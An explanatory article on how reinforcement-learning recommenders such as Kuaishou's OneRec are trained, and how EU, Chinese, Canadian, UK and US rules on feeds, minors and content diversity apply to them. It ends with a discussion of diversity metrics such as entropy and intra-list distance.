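# Auditing reinforcement-learning recommenders for compliance and content diversity, and who sets the rules

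## How recommenders learn, and where rules enter

A recommender selects and orders content for each user, such as the next video in a short-video app, the posts in a social feed or the advertisements between them. Companies train recommenders on engagement signals, which are behaviours they interpret as interest, such as viewing time, likes and shares. Some companies use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and feedback to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward over time. Legislators, regulators and the companies themselves add requirements that maximising engagement would not meet by itself. For example, they may want certain material kept out of a feed, or may object to an hour of videos on a single theme. Engineers call such a requirement a constraint, a limit that the recommender must respect while it maximises its reward. In an audit, someone other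 than the team that runs the system checks whether it meets a stated requirement.

### One swipe

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has 400 million daily users on its two main feeds. Its recommender receives more than 400,000 requests every second and has less than half a second to answer each one, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) by company engineers.

No model can examine billions of videos closely in that time, so large platforms split the work into stages. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists these as retrieval, ranking and re-ranking. Retrieval cuts the catalogue down to a set of candidates. A common method uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a string of numbers and another to do the same for each video, then keeps the videos whose numbers best match the user's. This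 is fast because the company can compute the videos' numbers in advance. Ranking applies a slower and more exact model to the candidates. Typically, it predicts how likely the user is to watch each video to the end, like it or share it, and combines the predictions into one score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order of the whole list, and may move a video down because it resembles the one above it.

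*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender built at Kuaishou. Each time a user watches some of a video, perhaps likes it, and swipes on, the system records the information it had about the user beforehand, the video it recommended, the user's response, and the information it had afterwards. Training uses batches of these records to adjust the model. The adjusted model picks the next videos, which produce the next records.

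### What reinforcement learning adds

The simplest way to train on such records is to predict the next item the user will engage with. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) calls this objective myopic because it ignores how a recommendation affects the rest of the session. Reinforcement learning also credits each recommendation with what happens after it.

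Their own system recommends music. Each track earns 1 point for a like, plus a tenth of a point times the fraction of the track that the listener heard. The value of a session is the sum of these points, with each later track discounted by a further factor of 0.9. Suppose the system must choose between two tracks. The listener would like the first and play it through, then leave, for a value of 1.1. The listener would play the second through without liking it, but would then play through and like two more tracks, for a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.1, or about 1.98. A model that maximizes only the immediate points picks the first track, while one that maximizes the value of the session picks the second. With a longer horizon, the value can also include whether the listener returns the next day.

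Four terms describe the same thing in the video app. The *state* is what the recommender knows at the moment of the swipe: the user's recent videos and reactions, the device and location, the features of the candidates. The *action* is the video it shows. The *reward* is the number it receives for the result, such as seconds watched. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives, for every state, the probability of showing each available video, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. (Policy in this sense has nothing to do with the policies of companies or governments, for which "rules" is the clearer word.)

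A recommender that learns in this way sees reactions only to items that some recommender chose to show. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem at YouTube, where the logs reflected the choices of earlier versions and of other recommenders running alongside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts one of the paper's simulations, which has ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system shows the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best only once. Without correction, the learner reinforces each item by its worth multiplied by how often it appeared. The best item scores only 10 × 1, while the middle two score 5 × 6 and 6 × 5, so the learner settles on the middle. The correction weights each record by the probability that the new policy would make that choice, divided by the probability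 that the old one would. The learner then finds the best item. The correction cannot help with items the old system never showed, because the logs contain no records of them.

Once a new model is live, its own choices enter the data. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), a sequel from the same Kuaishou team, tests the effect by comparing two versions trained on about the same number of examples. One learned from reactions to the older pipeline's recommendations, and the other from a mixture that included reactions to the new model's own. Compared with the existing model on the main app, the first version lowered comments by 5.0% and video views by 0.9%, while the second raised them by 6.4% and 0.7%. Learning from reactions to its own recommendations helped the new model on the measures Kuaishou tracks.

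The appendix of that report has less favorable results. In a live test that sent every request in the test group to the new model, comments on the main app rose by 29% compared with the previous model, but views of "cold-start" videos, which are too new to have much of a record, fell by 44.7% there and by 36.7% on the lighter version of the app. A measure the team calls cluster density, presumably of how tightly the recommended videos bunch together, rose by 11.7% and 7.9% respectively. Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning, and they differed in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

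### Which systems use it

Public documentation of reinforcement learning in working recommenders comes from a few companies. The classic example is YouTube, where Chen and colleagues used it in production to choose among millions of videos and reported gains in live experiments. That work is now old and says little about what YouTube runs today. At Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues fully launched their method after a test in which viewing time rose by 0.38% and shares by 3.4% over the existing ranking model, while comments fell by 0.6%. They treat a 0.1% change in viewing time as significant. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2023) describes an application to advertising at Meta, where the usual system fills each slot by immediate expected return. In a live test on a system that handles billions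 of impressions a day, the method improved long-term engagement.

The newest group is generative recommenders, which replace the separate stages with one model. OneRec represents every video by three codes, from coarse to fine, and generates the next video's codes one after another, much as a language model generates words. It first learns to imitate what the old pipeline showed. Then it generates 512 candidates for each user in a sample, a second model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the candidates that score above their group's average more likely. By mid-2025 OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's two main feeds and all of them in its local-services business. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) cites sister systems for live-streaming and e-commerce. *RECAP* (2026) used reinforcement learning for a narrower job on Kuaishou's overseas service, writing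 short text profiles of users' interests. In a week-long test, users spent 0.14% more time in the app.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan far ahead. Matveev and colleagues point out that OneRec in effect learns to agree with the model that scores it, which is not the same as maximising long-term reward. OneRec's second version uses real reactions instead, but one video at a time. It compares how long the user watched with how long the same user watched earlier videos of similar length. Results in the top quarter count as +1, an explicit "dislike" as −1, and everything else as 0. The team picked viewing time because it tracks time in the app and retention over seven days, and concedes that the model does not yet optimise long-term value directly. For an auditor, the reward and the time horizon therefore matter more than the fact that a feed "uses reinforcement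 learning".

Most outsiders cannot tell whether a recommender uses reinforcement learning, because platforms seldom disclose how they train. X is a partial exception, having released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The overview in xAI's *x algorithm* describes a model that predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and a final score that is a weighted combination of those predictions. It does not mention reinforcement learning. Even published code can leave out what matters most. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP, notes that an earlier version, released in 2023 when the company was still Twitter, lacked key parameters, feature sets and model weights.

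The law does not depend on the training method either. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), for example, sets duties for recommenders of every kind, so much of the relevant evidence is about recommenders in general. An experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), suggests that switching on the "For You" feed moves political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persists after users go back to a chronological feed. This is evidence of how an engagement-ranked feed can affect people, but it cannot separate the effect of one training method from another.

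### Compliance and diversity

Recommenders are subject to two main kinds of rules. One is the compliance constraint, which carries out a legal duty or a platform's own content rule. X's code filters out posts that are unsafe or otherwise ineligible, according to *What changed*, an anonymous guide to the repository. Kuaishou has a compliance rule about "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos. The OneRec team found that, without filtering afterwards, their model showed noticeably more of this material than the old system had. They set a target share, *f*, and when the farms' share of videos exceeds it, training multiplies the reward for their videos by a factor *α* between 0 and 1. The farms' exposure fell by 9.59%, and viewing time held steady.

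A diversity constraint governs how similar or varied the recommended items may be. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the code, explains that X applies one to authors by demoting repeated posts from the same account within a short period. Another example is a re-ranking step that picks a varied subset of the highest-scoring videos. Zheng and colleagues give diversity as a typical aim of re-ranking.

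Safety rules and variety rules need different checks. An examiner can test a safety filter one post at a time, but has to look at a sequence of posts to judge variety. For example, every post in a feed may pass the safety test even if all of them give dieting advice.

Engineering papers also use "constraint" in a third, purely commercial sense. In Cai and colleagues' system, the constraints are minimum levels of likes, shares and similar responses that the recommender must maintain while it tries to increase viewing time. Meeting them is evidence that a recommender can balance several kinds of engagement, but it doesn't show whether the recommender can also follow a legal rule.

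Where engineers put a rule also affects how easily anyone can find it. In a staged pipeline, a rule is often a separate step visible in the code, such as X's filters. The OneRec team argues against adding rules stage by stage, because fixing one problem this way tends to cause another, and prefers to write them into the reward. The cap on content farms is then not a separate step in the finished recommender, but it can still be found in the training set-up and in its effect on what users see.

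Any such rule raises the questions of who wrote it, what numerical values it was given, and who checks it. Kuaishou's own staff decided which creators counted as content farms and how much of their work was too much. The published account expresses the rule as *f* and *α* but doesn't give their values. The 9.59% figure comes from Kuaishou's own experiment.

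## Rules set by legislators, regulators and settlements

Public authorities can regulate the process around a recommender, for example by making the company explain how the feed works or assess its risks. They can also regulate the recommender's output (what appears in the feed) or its objective (what it learns to maximise, and from which engagement signals). An auditor can check a disclosure by reading it and an output by sampling feeds, but needs access to the training set-up to check an objective.

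Few of the rules below contain a number that an engineer could use directly in training. The numbers in them mostly concern ages, minutes and catalogue sizes, and none sets a minimum level of variety for a feed.

| Rule | Written by | Most exact demand on a feed | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | EU Parliament and Council | An option without profiling, on very large platforms | Process and user choice |
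| DSA, Articles 28, 34 and 35 | EU Parliament and Council; European Commission guidelines | A "high level" of safety for minors; a yearly risk assessment | Mostly process |
| KIDS Act, Article 10 (proposal) | European Commission | Implicit engagement signals off by default for under-18s | Objective |
| Algorithm provisions of 2022 | China's internet regulator and three other agencies | Approved values in prominent positions | Process, output and objective |
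| Online Streaming Act | Canadian Parliament; broadcasting regulator | Discoverable Canadian programmes, by any algorithm | Output |
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive, Article 13 | EU Parliament and Council | At least 30% European works in a catalogue | Catalogue and its presentation |
| Children's codes | Ofcom, the UK regulator | No suicide, self-harm, eating-disorder or pornographic content | Output |
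| Alabama settlement | State attorney general and TikTok | An option without personalisation, for teenagers | User choice |

### What the Digital Services Act leaves to the platform

Article 27 of the DSA requires all but the smallest online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommenders, meaning the criteria that matter most in choosing what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several ways of ordering the feed must let users switch between them at any time. A company can meet much of the disclosure duty with a paragraph explaining that the feed depends on viewing history, likes and location. The article does not require it to publish the weights, the reward or the training method, which is one reason outsiders still cannot tell which feeds use reinforcement learning.

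Article 38 also requires platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that works without profiling. In EU data-protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. A chronological list of posts or a list of what is popular in the user's country would qualify. The rule is easy to check because the option is either there or not. But it doesn't require the option to be the default or to be any good, and it doesn't limit the personalised feed, which most users may never leave.

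The broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which also apply only to the very large platforms. As *Just One More Video…* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains, such a platform must assess every year the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service. These risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, civic debate and elections, and harm to minors, public health or people's physical and mental well-being. The platform must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The possible measures listed include adapting the recommender, changing the interface, age checks and parental controls.

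The DSA lets the company choose from a list of measures. Suppose a platform finds that its feed gives some teenagers long runs of dieting videos. It could cap the number of such videos in an hour, lower their reward in training, show a warning, or add a parental control. The DSA does not require any of these in particular, or specify how varied the feed should be afterwards. A fixed figure for variety would be simpler to enforce, but it is hard to think of one that would suit a video app, a shopping site and a professional network. The drawback of this flexibility is that the platform initially sets the standard by which others will judge it, including the auditors it hires each year under Article 37.

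### The guidelines on minors

Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for a high level of privacy, safety and security. In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer calls this provision very vague and says the EU's expectations became clearer only when the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will use them to assess compliance, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes in *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors*, so a platform that ignores them takes a risk.

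Their section on recommenders (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a young user wants. "Implicit engagement-based signals" are inferences from behaviour, such as viewing time and click-through rates. "Explicit user-provided signals" include selected topics, survey answers, reports, and buttons such as "show me less". Platforms should give priority to explicit signals and use implicit ones only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that had argued for this distinction, says no regulatory framework had included it before.

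Here the Commission comes closer to regulating the recommender's objective than the legislators did in the DSA itself. One version of Kuaishou's recommender, described earlier, counts an unusually long view as +1 and a press of the "dislike" button as −1. For a minor in the EU, the platform would have to justify using the long view but not the dislike. A like is harder to classify. It is deliberate, so it could count as an explicit preference, but the definition does not mention it, and users often give likes during the same quick scrolling that produces the viewing times. And since the platform itself carries out the best-interests assessment, it could conclude that viewing time serves minors well enough.

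Under the guidelines, platforms should prioritise "parameters and metrics related to accuracy, diversity, inclusivity and fairness". The guidelines don't define diversity, set a target for it or rank the four aims, although accuracy and diversity can conflict. For someone who has just watched six football videos, the most accurate prediction is often another football video. Platforms should also nudge minors to search for new content after "a certain amount of interaction", but each platform chooses the amount.

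The Commission advises platforms to prevent recommendations that could endanger minors, "particularly when encountered repeatedly". The examples include unrealistic beauty standards, dieting, and content that glorifies or trivialises anxiety and depression. This advice addresses what is often called a rabbit hole, a feed that narrows to repeated content on one theme as the user keeps watching it. The Commission has not defined how much repetition is too much, so whoever applies the advice has to decide whether the limit is, for example, three dieting videos in an hour or ten in a week.

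Other recommendations are much easier to test. Minors should be able to reset their feed "completely and permanently". Content a minor has reported should disappear from the recommendations for good, and similar content should become less visible. A researcher with a test account could check both in an afternoon. The recommender should also not rely on behaviour the company has tracked outside the platform, or on so much of a minor's behaviour inside it that it captures "all or most" of what they do there, but only the company can see that data.

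The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants the Commission to issue technical guidance on which metrics platforms should use, such as surveys of users' experience, and which methods, including long-term experiments that withhold a change from some users (a holdout group) to measure its effect. Without such guidance, two platforms could calculate their "diversity" scores in different ways, and an auditor would have no basis for comparing them.

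### The findings on addictive design

Article 35 is worded so openly that enforcement partly determines what it requires. On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the DSA. A preliminary finding is a formal statement of suspicion, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists four addictive features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system".

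The Commission says that TikTok did not properly assess the harm these features could do, and disregarded indicators of compulsive use such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also says that TikTok's countermeasures do not work well, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission considers that TikTok needs to change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, and "adapting its recommender system".

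Those last four words are the announcement's only detail on how the recommender should change. They could mean a different reward, a cap on similar videos, less weight on viewing time, or a feed that stops recommending after midnight. The complaint about indicators is more useful to an auditor, because platforms already log night-time use and how often a user opens the app, and the Commission evidently expects risk assessments to cover both. If a recommender's reward includes time in the app or a quick return to it, engineers can see a rise in these measures as success when the regulator sees it as a sign of harm.

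TikTok has called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of the worldwide annual turnover of its parent, ByteDance. The Verfassungsblog scholars note that the press release cites no specific articles, and they infer that the case rests on Articles 34, 35 and 28. They also point out that the release mentions vulnerable adults, which extends the case beyond child protection.

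On 10 July 2026 the Commission found that Meta had not done enough to mitigate the risks that Facebook and Instagram pose to users' mental health, including children's, and mainly targeted infinite scroll and autoplay, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Both are interface features that a company could remove without retraining any model. It is not yet clear how far the Commission will press for changes to the recommender itself.

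### A limit on engagement signals: the KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would turn part of the Commission's advice into law. It is best known for its proposed ban on children under 15 opening their own accounts on risky social networks and video platforms, but Article 10, on recommenders, would protect everyone under 18.

Under the terms Rijo (2026) reports in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, a platform must design recommendations for minors that do not exploit their vulnerability or attention, and must evaluate the system with metrics that capture quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. The recommender must give "priority and primary weight" to the preferences that users state. The platform must disable by default any recommendation driven by implicit engagement signals from a minor's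 behaviour. It must not rely on personal data from outside the service or expose minors to suggested content that puts their privacy, safety or security at risk, including when the risk comes from repeated exposure.

Much of this repeats the 2025 guidelines, but the default is different. The guidelines let a platform learn from a minor's viewing time once it has satisfied itself that this is in the minor's interest. Article 10 would require that kind of recommendation to be off by default. This is weaker than a ban, and its practical effect would depend on who may switch the recommendations back on and how insistently the app may invite them to. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, writes that the proposal calls for a ban on "profiling-based recommender feeds", which would be a wider rule because a feed built on a teenager's stated interests could also involve profiling.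 Rijo's account, which goes through the proposal article by article, supports the narrower reading.

"Primary weight" does not yet have a numerical definition. Suppose a recommender scores each video using the user's stated interests, weighted at 0.4, and popularity, freshness and language, each weighted at 0.2. Stated interests have the largest single weight, but the other three signals together outweigh them. Even a large weight can have no effect on the ranking. If a teenager has selected football and every candidate video is about football, the stated preference adds the same amount to each score, and the other signals decide the order whatever their weights.

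The limit covers signals from a minor's own behaviour, but a reinforcement-learning recommender could learn from adults' viewing times which videos hold people's attention. It could then apply this to a 16-year-old who has ticked "football", picking the football videos most likely to keep them watching without using anything they had watched. The limit, as Rijo reports its wording, might not prevent this, although the general duty not to exploit minors' attention might. To close this gap, a drafter would have to regulate what the recommender is rewarded for as well as the data about the individual user.

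Other articles treat the recommender as a risk in itself. The age limit of 15 applies to any service that does at least one of five things, including making recommendations based on profiling and suggesting contacts or content from outside the user's existing connections. Children under 13 could use only video services designed for them, through a guardian's account, with all recommender features off and a limit of one hour a day. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that Article 9 forbids social media and video platforms to encourage compulsive use by minors, including through autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. The duties on safe design apply to every user unless the provider has established that the user is over 18.

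Article 10 gives variety less prominence than the 2025 guidelines, which named "diversity" as one of four qualities that platforms should prioritise. The metrics Rijo lists for Article 10 concern quality, safety and mental health. A platform might still have to vary its feed for safety, to avoid harmful repetition, but a feed made up entirely of harmless cat videos would raise no problem under that duty.

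Dreyer's analysis suggests that the EU has approached the matter through signals and settings because it has a firmer legal basis for regulating these than for regulating what teenagers see. Protecting minors in the media traditionally depends on judging individual items, which falls under cultural policy and so belongs to the member states. The draft almost exclusively regulates how services work, whatever content they carry, so the Commission can rely on its power to harmonise the internal market.

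The draft would also shift the burden of proof to very large platforms, which would have to show that their services are safe by design, submit compliance plans, and put new products before an independent auditor, LaCasse reports. The Commission would aim to finish investigations within 90 days and could impose fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue. Social media and video platforms would come under the authorities that already enforce the DSA.

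None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree. Parliament may want to go further. In November 2025 it passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms to protect minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The vote was 483 to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, followed the KIDS Act within weeks. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two drafts are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

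### China: approved values and scattered content

The Chinese authorities regulate the content of feeds much more openly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies issued provisions on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions apply to search rankings, news feeds, short videos and several other kinds of algorithm, and they regulate the process, the output and the objective.

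The process rule, Article 24, requires a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people to register with the Chinese regulator within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of it. It is not an audit, because the provider describes its own system. The regulator publishes part of each entry, so the public can learn that a recommender exists and roughly what it does.

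Article 6 obliges providers to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", the Chinese government's usual phrase for uplifting and loyal content. Article 11 requires them to actively present content that fits mainstream values in prominent places such as home screens, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows, but it sets no quota. Platforms therefore have to infer how much is enough from what officials praise and punish, and they have good reason to show too much rather than too little.

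Article 8 applies to a recommender's objective, prohibiting algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or that violate law or ethics. Its aim resembles that of the EU's cases against TikTok and Meta, but the provisions don't specify how to measure addiction. An engineer would have to choose a measure, such as hours per day or use after midnight, before turning the prohibition into a constraint.

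Article 12 is more specific about engineering techniques than any EU text on recommenders. It encourages providers to remove duplicates and to "scatter" content, which means separating similar items so that they do not appear one after another. But it does not require either technique, and it does not specify how far apart similar items should be or how a provider should judge similarity. A re-ranking step that never puts two videos from the same account side by side would count as scattering, even if all the accounts were posting about the same celebrity.

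Article 17 of the provisions gives users the right to an option that does not target their personal characteristics, or to a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. It also lets them select or delete the tags that the system has attached to them. The article resembles Article 38 of the DSA but applies to providers of any size. The fines, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, are small compared with those under the DSA, but the authorities can also order a service to suspend updates, which would hurt a large platform far more.

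In November 2024 the same four agencies began a campaign, planned to last until mid-February 2025, against several problems with algorithms, including "information cocoons", the Chinese term for feeds that enclose users in what they already like. Their notice told platforms to build mechanisms to prevent cocoons and to make recommendations more diverse, and it prohibited pushing "highly homogenised" content to get users hooked. The notice turned the encouragement of 2022 into an instruction, but it still set no threshold for "highly". It also barred platforms from forcing users to choose interest tags. European regulators want the interests users state to take priority. The two positions are compatible as long as the choice stays voluntary, but the Chinese rule reflects a worry that users' own choices will narrow the feed, while the European position reflects a worry that platforms will ignore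 those choices.

### Rules that favour certain content

Some democracies also tell services what to promote, though they do so for cultural reasons and are more hesitant about algorithms. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 allows the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, to make orders on the "discoverability" of Canadian programmes, meaning how easily people come across them. The Act names original French-language programmes as an example. It mainly targets streaming services and largely exempts what ordinary users upload to social media.

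Parliament barred the CRTC from making a discoverability order that would require a specific algorithm or source code. In a direction issued later that year, the government told the regulator to prefer outcome-based rules that would need few changes to algorithms. A Canadian rule can therefore state a result and leave the method to the company. This suits an outside auditor, who could count how often Canadian programmes appear without seeing any code. The regulator still has to make the difficult choice of whether to count the programmes a service lists, the ones it recommends, or the ones people play.

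Article 13 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires on-demand services such as Netflix to ensure that European works make up at least 30% of their catalogues, and to give those works prominence. A service with 1,000 titles meets the 30% share with 300 European ones, even if its recommender gives them only 5% of the places on users' home screens. The prominence requirement should prevent that, but the directive sets no figure for it. The recitals suggest a dedicated section on the home page, a way to search for European works, or a minimum share of them in promotional banners, and a service could adopt all three without changing its personalised rows.

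Prominence duties can increase variety, for instance where the recommender would otherwise show little except American series. They can also reduce it if a service complies by promoting the same few domestic hits to everyone. These duties regulate where content comes from rather than how diverse it is, and whether the result is more diverse depends on how diversity is measured.

### Children's feeds in the United Kingdom

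British rules protect children mainly by keeping harmful content out of their feeds. Parliament listed the worst categories in the Online Safety Act 2023: pornography, and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A second list includes bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then wrote child-protection codes, which took effect in July 2025. Under these codes, services whose recommenders pose a medium or high risk should keep content that is likely to belong to the worst categories out of children's feeds, and should exclude content on the second list or give it low prominence. Large services should also let children signal that they do not want to see a recommended item.

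The law treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having met its duty. A company may use another method but must be able to justify it. This gives platforms a strong reason to follow the codes, and makes the codes more specific in practice than Article 35 of the DSA, which gives companies a list of possible measures to start from.

Exclusion has a target of zero, but its strictness in practice depends on the error rate of the classifier that identifies the content. If 1% of the 500 items a teenager sees each day would be harmful without a filter, a classifier that catches 90% of them still lets one through every other day on average. Engineers could make the classifier more sensitive, but it would then also remove more harmless material, such as videos by people recovering from an eating disorder. The codes do not set an acceptable error rate, so each company chooses its own.

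"Low prominence" is looser still, but it suits content such as reckless stunts, where a feed full of clips may do more harm than a single one. Neither measure requires the rest of the feed to be varied. The UK has since announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which would reduce the number of children protected by the codes' measures on social feeds.

### A rule by settlement: Alabama and TikTok

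In the United States, some of the newest rules come from lawsuit settlements. Alabama sued TikTok in 2025, claiming that its algorithm harmed children by serving them highly specific content and that the company knew it. They settled in September 2026, just before trial. TikTok will pay at least $100 million and change the app for teenagers in the state (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*).

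The only reported change that bears directly on the recommender is that teenagers will have the option of a feed without personalisation. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* describes the term in the same way. Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, instead reports "an end to" the customised "For You" page for these users. With an option, every teenager who does nothing keeps the engagement-driven feed, while ending it would be among the strictest feed rules anywhere. Two accounts, one of them by the Associated Press, describe an option, so that is the safer version to assume.

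The other terms are precise, and most concern time. Teenagers can use the app for up to two hours a day, but not between midnight and 6 a.m. Huamani reports that the app will prompt them to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. TikTok must also strengthen its age checks and content moderation. A tester in Alabama could verify the prompts with a phone and a stopwatch. But time limits do not change the recommender's objective, so a system that maximises viewing time would continue to do so within the two hours.

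The attorney general's office negotiated these terms with TikTok, without a legislative vote or a public consultation like the one that preceded the EU guidelines. The terms may still spread, as they are roughly similar to those Meta accepted in the summer of 2026 to settle claims by nearly every state. Alabama can also receive up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach qualifying settlements with TikTok in time, so it has a financial interest in those settlements.

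State legislatures are also writing rules for feeds. California's SB 976 requires a parent's consent before a minor gets a personalised feed, and TikTok has lost its first challenge to the law (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*). Measures for young people now range from restrictions on single features to platform bans. The *Youth Personalization Report* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, attributes this lack of consensus to the difficulty of the problem.

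Much of the disagreement is about who has to act. Under the Alabama settlement, as most accounts describe it, a teenager must ask for a feed without personalisation, while in California a parent must ask for a personalised one. Article 10 of the KIDS Act would turn off behaviour-based recommendations by default for every minor in the EU. A platform could offer the same two feeds in all three places and still produce very different results, because users tend not to change their default settings, as the Commission notes in its guidelines.

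## How content diversity is measured, and what raising it does

The European Commission wants platforms to prioritise diversity in minors' feeds, and Chinese regulators have told platforms to make their recommendations more diverse, but neither has defined the word. Practitioners do not agree on a definition either. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people involved with recommenders at a Dutch public broadcaster, news organisation and library. They gave each person 15 items and asked for a diverse selection of five. Even in this small and fairly similar group, people had different goals for diversity and looked at different properties of the items. The researchers doubt the field will ever agree on a standard definition, and would rather each organisation explain what it means by the word. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common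 each view is, but they do show that an auditor told to check "diversity" first needs a definition.

### Variety within one feed

A common measure of variety is entropy, which comes from information theory and rises as a feed covers more topics more evenly. If p(t) is the share of videos about topic t, the entropy of the feed, added up over all its topics, is

H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

If ten videos cover five topics, with two on each, each topic's share is 0.2 and the entropy is H = −5 × 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. If six of the videos were on one topic and the other four topics had one each, the entropy would be 1.77 bits. Ten videos on a single topic have an entropy of 0.

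Suppose the five topics are fasting, calorie counting, gym routines, meal plans and before-and-after photos. If a platform labels them all "weight loss", the same ten videos count as one topic and score 0 bits. If it gives every video its own label, they score 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten videos. The user sees the same feed in all three cases. Whoever defines the labels therefore largely determines the score, and a platform facing a legal minimum of 2 bits could meet it by splitting a category in its database.

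Entropy also treats all topics as equally far apart, so that fasting differs from calorie counting as much as from football. Intra-list distance, the average distance between the items in a list, avoids this. It requires a function d(i, j) that gives the difference between two videos, for example from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For a list of n videos, it adds up the distances between all pairs and divides by the number of pairs:

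ILD = Σ d(i, j) ÷ [n(n − 1) ÷ 2]

The ten weight-loss videos form 45 pairs, five of which share a topic. If d is 0 for the same topic and 1 for different topics, the average distance is 40/45, or 0.89. If an engineer decides that any two different weight-loss topics are 0.2 apart, the average drops to 0.18. The second figure is probably closer to what a viewer would notice, but both depend equally on somebody's judgement.

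A poor distance function can make the measure almost useless. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) tested recommenders on a Microsoft News dataset and calculated distances from the words in each article. Four neural recommenders all scored between 0.98 and 0.99, because almost any two news articles use different words. All four would have met a legal minimum of 0.95, so that minimum would have guaranteed readers very little. *Diversity of What?* cites a user study which found that list similarity could be a good proxy for what people perceive as diverse, but only if the developers had validated it for their application.

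Neither formula depends on the order of the videos. A feed that shows both fasting videos, then both calorie-counting videos, and so on has the same entropy and average distance as one that alternates the topics. Checking whether a feed follows China's advice to "scatter" similar items would therefore take another measure, such as the number of videos between two on the same topic.

### The catalogue and the user's past

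Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one user. It describes the whole platform and can move in the opposite direction from the variety within individual feeds. Suppose a platform recommends ten videos to each of 1,000 users from a catalogue of 10,000. If every user gets ten videos that nobody else sees, all on one topic, coverage is 100% but each feed has an entropy of 0. If everyone gets the same ten videos, two on each of five topics, coverage is 0.1% but each feed has an entropy of 2.32 bits.

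Coverage counts a video shown once the same as one shown a million times. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) therefore lists an inverse Gini index among the standard measures. The Gini index, also used to measure income inequality, is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it.

Calibration compares a feed with what the user has watched or read before. In the 2020 paper that first set out several of the measures below, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, adopt a formula by the researcher Harald Steck. Let r(c) be the share of category c in the user's history and q(c) its share in the recommendations. Then

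Calibration = Σ r(c) × log [r(c) ÷ q(c)]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 when the feed matches the history exactly and grows as they diverge. If the feed leaves out a category, the formula divides by zero, so engineers mix a small amount of the history into q.

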